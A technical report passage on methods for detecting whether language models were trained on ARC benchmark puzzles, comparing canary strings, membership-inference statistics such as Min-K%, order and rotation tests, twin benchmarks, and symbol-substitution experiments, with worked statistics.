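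ARC grids can cause both false positives and false negatives. A 20 by 20 black grid with one 3 by 3 object in the middle, written as a string of 400 digits, contains 388 runs of 13 digits, and 343 of them are all zeros. Any training set that includes a blank grid contains that run, so the overlap would be at least 88% even if nobody had ever published the task. Counting each distinct run once reduces the problem, but simple shapes on a black background will still match by accident.

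Like developers' filters, the search can miss rotated and recoloured copies. A developer could catch these by converting every task to a standard form before searching. A program would generate the task's eight orientations, renumber the colours in each by order of first appearance, and keep the version that came first in numerical order. All rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of a task would then have the same standard form.

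Even this would miss a puzzle with the same rule and different grids. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for such looser matches in the training data of Olmo 3. The search used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It found duplicates in meaning for 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and exact duplicates for half of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. It's doubtful that an embedding designed for prose would show that two grids of digits follow the same rule.

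### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them from training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, popularised the idea in 2022. If a model can recite the code, its training data must have included a document containing it, because the code is practically impossible to guess.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 reliably outputs the BIG-bench canary string, and a follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reports the same of Claude Opus 4.5. But people also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation, so a model can learn it without seeing any test questions. Google has chosen not to filter by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the follow-up post that Google removes documents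 containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present. The commenter considered this the stronger method.

For the BIG-bench task based on ARC, the evidence of contamination goes beyond the canary string. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports that GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for several of 19 BIG-bench tasks, including this one. The model had evidently trained on ARC material, though the recalled code may not have included any puzzle answers.

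If a model can't recite a canary string, that is only weak evidence that ARC puzzles were absent from its training data, because anyone who pastes a puzzle into a forum post or converts the data to another format will probably leave the string out.

### Asking the model to finish an item

Another test gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that some models could recreate a benchmark's questions from its name alone.

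Researchers usually grade these tests by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text the model trained on than to one it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.49 both for a test that prompts a model to complete an item and for a quiz that asks it to pick out the original wording. A model may recite a famous benchmark that appears hundreds of times in its training data, but it can't recite most of the texts it has trained on. Accurate recall is therefore good evidence of contamination, but failure to recall is very weak evidence that the item wasn't in the training data.

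On ARC, it is better to withhold the input grid of the last demonstration than the test output. A model that solves the puzzle will produce the test output without having seen it before, but no amount of reasoning can fully determine the input grid.

Even then, an exact reproduction is good evidence only if the grid is hard to guess. In task a85d4709, every input is a 3 × 3 grid with one grey cell in each row, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible inputs. A model that follows this pattern would produce the missing input about 4% of the time without having seen it. Exactly reproducing a large grid with 20 coloured cells scattered at random would be very convincing evidence that the task was in the training data.

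### Membership inference from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for texts in the training data, so an unusually probable text may have been among them. But ordinary sentences are also probable, even when the model wasn't trained on them.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to get round this by looking only at the least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, while training would have made those words less surprising. Their statistic, Min-K%, is

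Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

where the sum covers the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and *E* is the number of tokens in that group. They set *k* to 20. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a row of an ARC grid has ten cells, and a model gives eight of them a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.10 and 0.05. With *k* = 20, only the two least likely cells count, and the score is the average of their log probabilities, (−2.30 − 3.00) ÷ 2 = −2.65. If the model had memorised the row, the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of −0.60. But an unseen row could get the same score if it continued an obvious pattern. ARC tasks are full of symmetry and repetition, so a high score may only mean that the grid is easy to predict.

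Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, which the method's inventors built from Wikipedia articles about events. The articles that the models had supposedly seen dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones from 2023 or later. This difference in dates made WikiMIA a much easier test than it looked, because the two groups could be told apart by date alone.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on the words in each article, without using a language model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen articles, it identified 94.7% of the seen ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. A rule that looked only at the latest date mentioned in the article identified 52.3%. On seven other collections, methods that ignored the model also beat the best published results.

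*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared five methods on texts without such a large gap in date and found most results close to random. The two main reasons it gives are that models train on enormous amounts of text and that they typically train on each piece only about once. WikiMIA is still used despite the date problem. *Gap-K%* (2026) presents a newer method and evaluates it on both WikiMIA and a second collection designed to avoid that problem.

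The most careful comparison so far is Shi, Xiang and colleagues' study of 18 methods. They matched seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, and confirmed that a classifier with no access to the model could not tell the two groups apart. Two methods reached the best AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how much a file-compression program can shrink it. Min-K% scored 0.66. Without matching, the AUC of individual methods changed by up to 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

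A test with an AUC of 0.68 is too weak to establish that any single task was in the training data. If scores for seen and unseen items are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen items would catch only about 16% of the items the model had trained on.

Among the methods that worked at all, the average AUC was 0.86 on problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other pages, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference. ARC is also a purpose-built dataset with a rigid format, so its tasks may be easier to detect than most text, but this is an untested guess.

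Stronger methods train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and compare the suspect model with both groups. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that a method of this kind easily beats chance. Such a method would be far too expensive to use on a leading commercial model, and the auditor would need to know roughly what else that model had trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared tests that use only a model's written answers, and all had an AUC of about 0.5, which is roughly chance.

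### Adding up weak evidence over a whole benchmark

A test that does little better than chance on one item can still work on a whole benchmark, because weak evidence from each item adds up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference succeeds on language models only when the tester can combine evidence from many documents.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many are enough. Let *e* be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. For an audit of *m* items with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable contaminated share is about

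2.486 ÷ (*e*√*m*).

The auditor also needs clean items for comparison, and ARC's private tasks are the obvious choice. With *n* clean items, *m* in the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/*m* + 1/*n*). The table below applies the formula to the public evaluation sets, again assuming normal curves of equal width.

| AUC on a single task | Version 1 (400 public, 100 private) | Version 2 (120 public, 120 private) |
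|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| 0.68 | 42% | 49% |
| 0.88 | 17% | 19% |

A model could therefore have trained on 40% of the public tasks in either version and still often pass an audit that used the best general-purpose test. If the test were only slightly better than guessing, the model could have trained on all of them. An audit that finds no evidence of contamination means little unless the auditor reports how much contamination the test could have detected. These figures are rough. Shihab and colleagues checked the formula in nine settings that met their conditions for a valid audit, and its recommended sample sizes were wrong in all nine.

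*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that combine evidence in this way. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

The first, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several membership scores and uses a statistical test to compare the suspect items with items the model has definitely not seen. In the simplest experiment, on sections of a public training set, it was right 28 times out of 32. But it gave false alarms when the two groups of items differed in some other way. This could happen on version 2 of ARC, because ARC Prize put newly written tasks in the hidden sets where it could, so the hidden and public tasks may differ in other ways. The method also needs many items. Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison alone, over eight times the number of tasks in version 2's public evaluation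 set.

A variant called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the unseen items with synthetic ones. It did badly because a few thousand texts were not enough to train a convincing generator.

CoDeC, the third method, measures whether a model becomes more confident about an item after being shown another item from the same dataset. The extra item usually raises confidence if the dataset is new to the model. If the model was trained on the dataset, the extra item adds nothing and may even lower its confidence. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. In the same simple experiment, CoDeC flagged every set of texts, including the 16 that the models had not trained on. It had apparently detected the models' familiarity with this type of text.

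CoDeC can't show that a model has seen a particular ARC task, but it might be a reasonable way to measure familiarity with ARC in general. If an example task doesn't help a model predict the next one, the model has probably already learned ARC's format and style.

### Whether the model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that controls the rate of false alarms without any unseen items. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason to expect a model that was not trained on the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other. If a model has memorised part of the file, it should assign the published order a higher probability.

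The tester calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order, does the same for *m* random shuffles, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) ÷ (1 + *m*).

The test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not seen the file. With 99 shuffles it can't fall below 1/100, however high a probability the model assigns to the published order. Oren and colleagues therefore describe a version that splits the file into sections, compares the published order of each section with the average of its shuffles, and combines the differences in a *t*-test. This version can produce much smaller *p*-values with the same amount of computing.

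To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmarks. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data and detected all seven that appeared ten times or more. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They also tested several public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. Their one suspicious result for a model called Mistral was on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions also abbreviated "ARC" but unrelated to the ARC benchmarks in this report.

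The order test doesn't suit ARC very well. ARC Prize publishes each task as a separate file, and a developer may shuffle those files before training, which would leave no common order for the test to detect.

The demonstrations within a task have a published order, but three demonstrations can be arranged in only six ways. An uncontaminated model would assign the highest probability to the published order in about one task out of six, or about 67 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in version 1 if all had three demonstrations. The count would reach 80 or more by chance about 4% of the time. A higher count would be suspicious, unless the designers tended to put the simplest demonstration first, because a model might assign that order a higher probability without ever having seen the task.

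### Comparing a task with its equivalent copies

ARC allows a similar test that doesn't depend on order. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring a whole task produces a new task that is logically the same. A model that has never seen any version would not be expected to favour the published one. Ranking a text among alternatives is an older idea than the order test. Oren and colleagues say the closest relative of their test is exposure, a 2019 measure that compares a suspect sequence with random ones.

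The following example is not a published result. The grey-cell task uses black and four other colours. If black stays the same, the other four can become any four of the nine remaining colours, which gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 colourings. With eight orientations, the task has up to 24,192 versions.

The tester picks 99 of these at random, leaving out the published one, and writes all 100 versions in the same format. For each version, the tester adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to all the digits, including the test output. Suppose the published version scores −212 and the best of the copies scores −215. No copy beats the published version, so

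*p* = (1 + 0) ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01.

If three copies had scored higher, *p* would be 0.04.

A *p*-value of 0.01 on a single task proves little, because about four of 400 unseen tasks would reach it by chance. Counting the tasks with a *p*-value of 0.05 or less makes more sense. An uncontaminated model would average 20 such tasks, and if the tasks were independent, it would have 30 or more only about 2% of the time.

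This calculation assumes that an uncontaminated model has no preference among the copies, which is probably false. ARC's designers have colour habits, and if they often use grey for markers, a model that has seen other ARC tasks will assign a higher probability to a grey marker than to a pink one. Gemini 3 appears to have learned ARC's colour code, which suggests that a model can pick up such conventions. Some digits are also more common than others in ordinary text.

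Orientation causes a similar problem. After a quarter-turn, the marker in the grey-cell task determines the colour of its column instead of its row. Columns may be harder to predict for a model that processes a grid line by line, so it would score lower on the rotated copies whether or not it had memorised the original. The tester could avoid this particular problem by using only reflections and half-turns, which keep rows as rows and still leave up to 12,096 versions. In other tasks, objects fall downwards, and a model trained on text about gravity may do worse on copies in which they fall upwards.

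The best remedy is to run the same test on private tasks, whose original versions reflect the same habits but have never been published. Suppose the original gets a *p*-value of 0.05 or less in 12 of the 100 private tasks in version 1 of the benchmark, and in 88 of the 400 public ones. The private rate of 12% shows how much the designers' habits contribute, and the public rate is 10 points higher, at 22%. The standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points, so this would be fairly good evidence that the model had trained on some of the public tasks. Only ARC Prize could run this comparison, and only on a model it could download, since it would otherwise have to send private tasks to an outside company.

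The test can also miss contamination. Many contest networks are trained on rotated and recoloured versions of every public task, so a network might have learned a task thoroughly and still assign all its versions about the same probability. The test therefore works best on models that were trained on the published files as part of their internet data, and worst on systems whose developers deliberately trained them on ARC.

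### Contamination in reinforcement learning

Tests based on token probabilities work because ordinary training directly raises the probability of the training text. But reinforcement learning rewards correct answers regardless of how the model words them. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models through reinforcement learning. Min-K%, one such test, then had an average AUC of 0.49 on one model and 0.42 on another, where 0.5 is chance. This weakness matters for ARC because its tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning.

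Tao and colleagues proposed a test called Self-Critique. It relies on the tendency of a rewarded model to settle on one way of solving each problem it has practised. The tester asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. At each token of both solutions, the tester measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next, given by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

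where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The contamination score is the cosine similarity between the two sequences of entropies, multiplied by the length of the shorter solution divided by that of the longer. A high score suggests that the model couldn't get away from a practised solution.

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. Some of the test sets were very small. One was a mathematics contest with 30 problems, 15 of which went into training. At that size, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 with carefully matched items, its AUC was 0.47. They used models that had gone through ordinary large-scale training, so the effect may appear only when a model has been trained intensively on a small set of problems.

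Self-Critique could also give false alarms on ARC. A mathematics problem often has several good solutions, but an ARC task is supposed to have one rule. A model that has worked out the rule of an unseen task has little room to reason differently the next time.

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) remove key information from a problem and measure how far the model's internal activity shifts, compared with the shift for similar problems. They also check whether the shifts point in the same direction and how much the activity varies when they reword the question. On problems the model had been trained on, removing information tended to cause larger shifts, while rewording made less difference than usual.

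The combined score had an AUC of up to 0.80, but the comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA. Gwak and colleagues used 30 problems of each kind. The practised ones came from each model's own training set and the unpractised ones from a single 2026 mathematics contest, so the test may partly have detected the difference in source. A classifier given only the problem text would have helped to rule this out.

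### Comparison with a freshly written twin

A twin benchmark shows whether having seen the items affects a model's score, while the methods so far try to show that the model has seen them. Researchers write new questions of the same style and difficulty, then measure how much worse the model does on them. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems written to match the older GSM8K. The ConStat test can use such a twin as its comparison benchmark.

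Comparing scores on older and newer questions can also help show whether a model was trained on the test items. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older CodeForces problems and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the chance that all ten successes would fall in the older group is 1 in 184,756. The gap is too large to be luck, but it could have arisen because the recent problems were harder.

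ARC's hidden sets can already be compared with the public ones, but chance differences between two sets of 120 tasks make the comparison imprecise. Pairing each public task with a new one would make the test more sensitive. Suppose a designer writes a partner for each of the 120 public evaluation tasks in version 2, with the same rule but new grids. In most pairs, a model solves both tasks or neither, but in 20 it solves only the published task and in 8 only the new one. It therefore scores 12 tasks, or 10 points, higher on the published tasks, with a standard error of √28 ÷ 120, or 4.4 points. If the published and new tasks were equally hard, a split of 20 to 8 or more in favour of the published tasks would happen about 2% of the time.

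The choice of twin determines what kind of contamination the comparison can detect. A twin with new grids but the old rule would expose a model that had memorised the answer grid, but not one that had memorised the rule. Detecting a memorised rule requires a twin with a different rule of similar difficulty, and designers can't be sure that two rules are equally hard until they have tested them on people.

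Neither kind of twin can detect all the benefits of contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training a model on near-copies of some benchmark items also improved its results on other items it had not been trained on. On ARC, this would be knowledge-dependent overfitting, which raises scores on both the original item and its twin.

### What an outsider can test on a closed model

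The table lists what each test needs and whether someone without special access could run it on a commercial model.

| Test | Needs | On a closed model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Training data | No | Finds exact copies but misses altered ones |
| Canary string | Ordinary prompts | Yes | Almost no false alarms about the string, but doesn't show that answers leaked |
| Completing an item | Ordinary prompts | Yes | AUC 0.49 |
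| Min-K% | Probabilities for a given text | Rarely | AUC 0.66 |
| Published order | Probabilities for a given text | Rarely | Reliable from about four copies |
| Equivalent copies | Probabilities for a given text | Rarely | Unknown |
| Self-Critique | Probabilities for the model's own answer | Sometimes | AUC from 0.47 to 0.70 |
| LaRA | Model weights | No | AUC up to 0.80, with unmatched items |
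| Twin benchmark | Ordinary prompts and new tasks | Yes | Depends on the number of tasks |

Many commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the few most likely next tokens. These are enough for Self-Critique, because its AUC hardly changed when Tao and colleagues used only the top three. But the test requires probabilities for the whole solution, and a reasoning model's reasoning is often hidden.

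A tester could partly get around the limit with ARC because its grids use only ten digits, so a list of the 20 most likely next tokens would usually include the correct one. The tester could feed the model a grid one cell at a time and record the probability of each digit. But testing a 1,000-cell task and 99 copies of it would take 100,000 calls, and a model trained for conversation may not continue a bare grid.

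An outsider can test a closed model by asking it to recite ARC material or by giving it new tasks. Recitation can prove that the model has seen some of the material, as it did for GPT-4-base, but a failure to recite doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen any. New tasks can show that a public score is too high if there are enough of them.

The developer can search its own training data, which is why Zarzecki and colleagues regard open records of that data as the most reliable evidence and statistical tests as a supplement. Fully open models such as OLMo 2 also let researchers measure how well the other tests work on ARC. They could search the training data for every public task, in standard form, and check which tests correctly identify the tasks that are there.

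## Whether scores survive a change in how the task is written

An outsider can give a closed model fresh tasks by rewriting the public ones so that they look different but follow the same rules. This takes less work than inventing new rules. The model's score should stay about the same if it works out each rule, and fall if it recalls stored grids.

In the grey-cell task, the row 0 0 5 becomes 3 3 3. A tester could replace the digits with symbols, so that ! ! % becomes @ @ @. Recolouring still uses digits but changes which ones appear, so that the row might start as 0 0 7 and become 8 8 8. The tester could also rotate the grids, or keep the notation and move the grey cells.

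Changing how a task is written should not matter to a solver that has found the rule. Chollet and colleagues describe the tasks as grids of discrete symbols, so the use of 5 for grey is arbitrary.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried the first of these changes on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had noticed that models often based their rules on the numbers that stand for colours, so they replaced each of the ten digits with its own symbol in the public evaluation tasks of versions 1 and 2. They ran the model twice with the digits and twice with the symbols, at medium reasoning effort.

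| | Digits | Symbols | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 points |
| Version 1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 points |
| Version 2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 points |
| Version 2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 points |

Both notations used the same tasks, so the drop can't come from one set being harder. The model's answers vary from run to run, but not enough to explain the average drop of 14 points on version 1. With 400 tasks, independent random variation in the answers gives that average a standard error of at most 2.2 points. On version 2, the average drop is 8 points with a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points.

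Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC tasks has made models such as GPT-5.2 overfit to the digits, and that the usual scores therefore overstate how well these models handle such puzzles in general. They call the experiment preliminary.

Their explanation is plausible. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 public ARC tasks, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a two-dimensional array of integers is enough to cue a model to apply what it knows about ARC. Replacing the integers with symbols would remove that cue, but it also changes several other things.

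### Other possible causes of the drop

A language model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, may merge neighbouring characters into a single token. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) gives the example of a task that turns 8686 into 6868. If 86 and 68 are each a single token, the model's input no longer shows that two digits change places. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) explains that the ARChitects' solver avoids such merges by cutting the model's set of tokens from more than 120,000 to 64.

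Symbols can merge into one token too, especially pairs that are common in computer code, such as && and //. Putting a space between cells usually prevents this, but the symbols still have other uses. A hash often starts a comment in code, and a dollar sign can start a formula. Beger and colleagues don't report checking how GPT-5.2's tokeniser handled the symbols.

Even a slight increase in copying errors could matter, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose symbols make the model miscopy one extra cell in every thousand. It would lose about 1% of its correct answers on grids of nine cells, but about 14% on grids of 150 cells. Anyone with the model's answers could test for this by checking whether accuracy drops more on larger grids.

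The model may also have found the right grid but written it in the wrong format. In the same paper's main experiments, which used digits, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted answers with stray brackets or unusual separators. This 12.3-point gain is almost as large as the drop seen with symbols on version 1. The same correction made no difference for o3 at medium effort, so GPT-5.2 may not have had this problem either.

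Models may also do worse with symbols because they have had more practice with number grids in general. They train on a vast number of tables, matrices and arrays in code, and on hardly any grids of punctuation marks. *Semantic Deception* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models did better on more probable inputs, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. So a model could do worse with symbols even if it had never seen an ARC puzzle.

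Finally, digits have an order that symbols lack. In one puzzle about objects above and below one another, o3 looked for the "largest" colour, which fitted both demonstrations only because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number. When a shortcut like this gives the right answer, switching to symbols removes the shortcut and may lower the score. Any model that knows numbers could find the shortcut, even without training on ARC.

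Changing the notation can also raise a score considerably. *Speak It Out* (2024) tested GPT-4 on three types of puzzle from 1D-ARC, a simplified version of ARC with one-dimensional grids. GPT-4 averaged 59.7% with the original symbols alone and 81.6% with an added description of the symbols in words, produced by fixed rules. The puzzles were the same, so a change of this size can come purely from how easily a model reads the input.

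### A control with other puzzles

A tester could find out how much of the drop is specific to ARC by making the same substitution in puzzles unlike ARC. The drop on those puzzles comes from the general difficulty of reading and writing the symbols. The drop on ARC includes that loss plus any additional loss from familiarity with ARC's digits, so subtracting the drop on the other puzzles from the drop on ARC gives the additional loss.

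Suppose GPT-5.2's score falls by 14 points on ARC and 9 points on the other puzzles. The estimate of *f* is then 5 points, and the other 9 points of the ARC drop are not specific to ARC. If both scores fall by 14 points, the experiment doesn't support the overfitting explanation. If only the ARC score falls, the explanation looks very strong.

The subtraction works only if symbols make the puzzles in both groups harder by the same amount, so the other puzzles should have grids of similar size and require a whole grid as the answer. They should also start from about the same score. Otherwise, which group appears to have the larger drop could depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of correct answers. GPT-5.2's drop, for example, was larger on version 1 in percentage points but larger on version 2 as a share of its correct answers (about 34%, against 18% on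 version 1).

Choosing the puzzles is difficult. Arithmetic is unsuitable because replacing the digits destroys information the solver needs. Sudoku uses digits only as labels, but models have practised it with digits so often that familiarity would affect their scores there too. The best candidates are probably newly invented grid puzzles that use digits only as labels and have little in common with ARC's objects and symmetries.

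The experiment would also have to be large. If a quarter of the tasks switch between solved and unsolved when the notation changes, the estimate of *f* from 400 tasks in each group has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so an effect of 5 points could easily be chance. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 1,500 tasks in each group, although repeated runs and several sets of symbols would reduce that number.

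The closest existing experiment used digit matrices, which are number versions of the pattern puzzles in IQ tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, apart from a small but significant drop on logic problems. People were also largely unaffected, except on problems that combined three rules. Moving the blank to be filled in substantially lowered both models' scores, but not people's.

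This mildly supports Beger and colleagues, because it shows that using symbols need not lower a model's scores much. But the models are old, and digit matrices are much smaller than most ARC grids, so a small rate of copying errors would barely affect the results.

A third group of tasks would make the control more informative. *PotARCin* includes P-ARC, a set of 50 new ARC-style tasks with original rules. A model trained before their release can't have memorised them, but it can be familiar with their style. If using symbols lowered its score more on the public ARC tasks than on P-ARC, that would suggest it had memorised particular tasks. If using symbols lowered its score more on P-ARC than on the unrelated puzzles, that would suggest familiarity with ARC's format. These comparisons would need far more than 50 new tasks.

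### Recolouring and rotation

Recolouring avoids most of the problems with symbols, because the model still reads grids of digits. The tester should probably leave 0 unchanged, since many number grids use it for empty space. The other nine digits can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. Accidental patterns in the order of the numbers should occur about as often in random recolourings as in the published tasks, so they should not affect the average much. If a model did clearly worse on recoloured tasks, it had probably memorised the originals or learned the designers' colour habits.

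Testing a current model with new colours would be easy and would usefully add to the symbol experiment. A model that lost 14 points with symbols but none with new colours would probably have trouble with the symbols themselves.

The available results for rotation are older. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 solved 21% of an easier set of 400 tasks and 8% of a harder set. Language models' accuracy could double or more when they had three attempts, with the tasks rotated and transposed. The models therefore solved some tasks in one orientation and failed them in another, which a solver that fully understood the rule wouldn't do.

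Allowing three attempts instead of one raises a model's score even without rotation. If a model has an independent 10% chance on each attempt, it solves about 27% of tasks within three. A fair comparison would also give the model three attempts at the original version. Rotation can also make a task harder to read, even for a model that has never seen the original.

### New instances of known rules

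Google's Michael Moffitt wrote generators that produce new examples of each of the 400 training tasks in version 1. A 2025 contest to write the shortest program that solved each task used them to catch memorised answers. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, explains that the organisers tested every program on hundreds of new examples per task, so a program that only stored the published grids would fail. The generators have also covered 500 tasks from version 2 since March 2026, according to the project's repository, Google's *ARC-GEN* (2025).

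A language model's result depends heavily on how much the generator changes the original task. In one task, three pink rectangles lie on a 15 by 15 cyan grid, and the solver has to draw green borders around them and fill any holes with yellow. ARC-GEN varies the rectangles' sizes and positions but keeps their number, the colours and the grid size. RE-ARC also changes the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. A program that looks for pink rectangles is correct for the original task but fails when RE-ARC makes them blue.

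Moffitt tested programs from the BARC project that already implemented the rules of 27% of the tasks. They succeeded on 100% of ARC-GEN's examples but only 3.7% of RE-ARC's. They failed because RE-ARC had changed the tasks, not because they contained memorised answers.

Language models show almost the same pattern. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues asked five models to write a program for each task's rule and ran the programs on new examples. The programs were correct for 57% to 79% of tasks on examples close to the originals, but for about 3% on RE-ARC's examples. Moffitt's result shows that correct programs do about as badly on RE-ARC, so the low score mostly reflects how far RE-ARC departs from the demonstrations and doesn't prove that the models had learned almost nothing general.

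The results on the closer examples are more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid for 88% of the original tasks but wrote a correct program for only 67%. The figures were 89% and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 63% and 65% for Kimi K2.5. Some of these models may have produced correct grids without a rule that works on other examples. Most of the faulty programs ran but returned a wrong grid. Beger and colleagues attribute this to a wrong rule, though a bug in the code could have the same effect.

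In *ARC-TGI*, Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026) generate whole tasks, with new demonstrations as well as new test inputs. Their 461 generators reject a task if its demonstrations don't show everything the solver needs to infer the rule. This removes the main objection to RE-ARC as a test. They took 50 tasks from each of 200 generators and dropped the few that were too long.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least one task from 190 of the generators, but only 50% of the tasks on average. The open model Qwen3-30B solved at least one task from 148 generators and 21% of the tasks overall. It solved more than 80% of the tasks from only 16 generators. Whether a model solves a published task can therefore depend on which example of the rule the designer chose. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency on 1,600 new tasks, where the best model solved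 all ten test inputs in fewer than 24% of tasks.

Qwen3-30B almost never solved a published task while failing every new version of it, as it should often have done if it had relied on memorised answers. It solved none of the new versions from 52 generators, but it had also failed the published task for 49 of them. That leaves at most three tasks where memorisation is the obvious explanation. A stronger model might give a different result, because it could have memorised more.

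### Why a drop need not mean memorisation

When a model is retested only on tasks it has already solved, its score will usually fall even if the tasks are unchanged, because some of the original successes were lucky.

In one *PotARCin* experiment, Beger and colleagues chose 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed five different tests of whether it understood the rule, including writing a program and repairing a faulty example. They then tested it ten more times on each task with new examples. It failed at least one of these rounds on 15 of the 20 tasks, which sounds as if its understanding was very fragile.

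However, when the original questions were repeated ten times, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the five tests in 25.5% of the repeats, compared with 30% of the rounds with new examples. With 200 rounds of each kind, a difference of 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The comparison is rough, because in the rounds with new examples GPT-5.4 kept its original program instead of writing another. Even so, most of the failures seem to come from ordinary variation between runs.

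A fair test of any alteration has to rerun the original tasks alongside the altered ones. Beger and colleagues did this in their symbol experiment, so the drop in scores they found on version 1 is convincing, even though its cause is uncertain.

### Why a stable score need not rule out familiarity

A reasoning model can undo a change of notation. If ! is by far the most common symbol in a grid, the model may treat ! as the background, rewrite the grid in digits and continue as usual. Its score would hardly change, whatever it had learned about ARC. Rotation and recolouring are also poor tests of contest solvers that trained on rotated and recoloured tasks.

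New instances of a task don't prevent a model from using a rule it has stored. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a benchmark in which tasks recur with new grids, so a stored answer is useless. The benchmark penalizes the learner for every demonstration it requests and every wrong answer. One of the paper's systems prompts a language model to write a program, saves any program that reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it when the task returns.

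| Model used with the program library | Saving on new instances of known tasks | Saving on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |

The savings are relative to the same system with its memory wiped before each instance. The savings on unfamiliar tasks are too small to distinguish from zero. The library handles new grids well, but it has not made either model better at finding rules.

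Using a model's weights to store what was learned can have a broader effect. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen saved 57% on known tasks and 29% on unfamiliar ones. Lehmann and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on generated tasks, which raised its accuracy from 6% to 17% on new tasks from the same generators. The trained model did less than a third as well on version 1's public evaluation tasks, though those are also harder.

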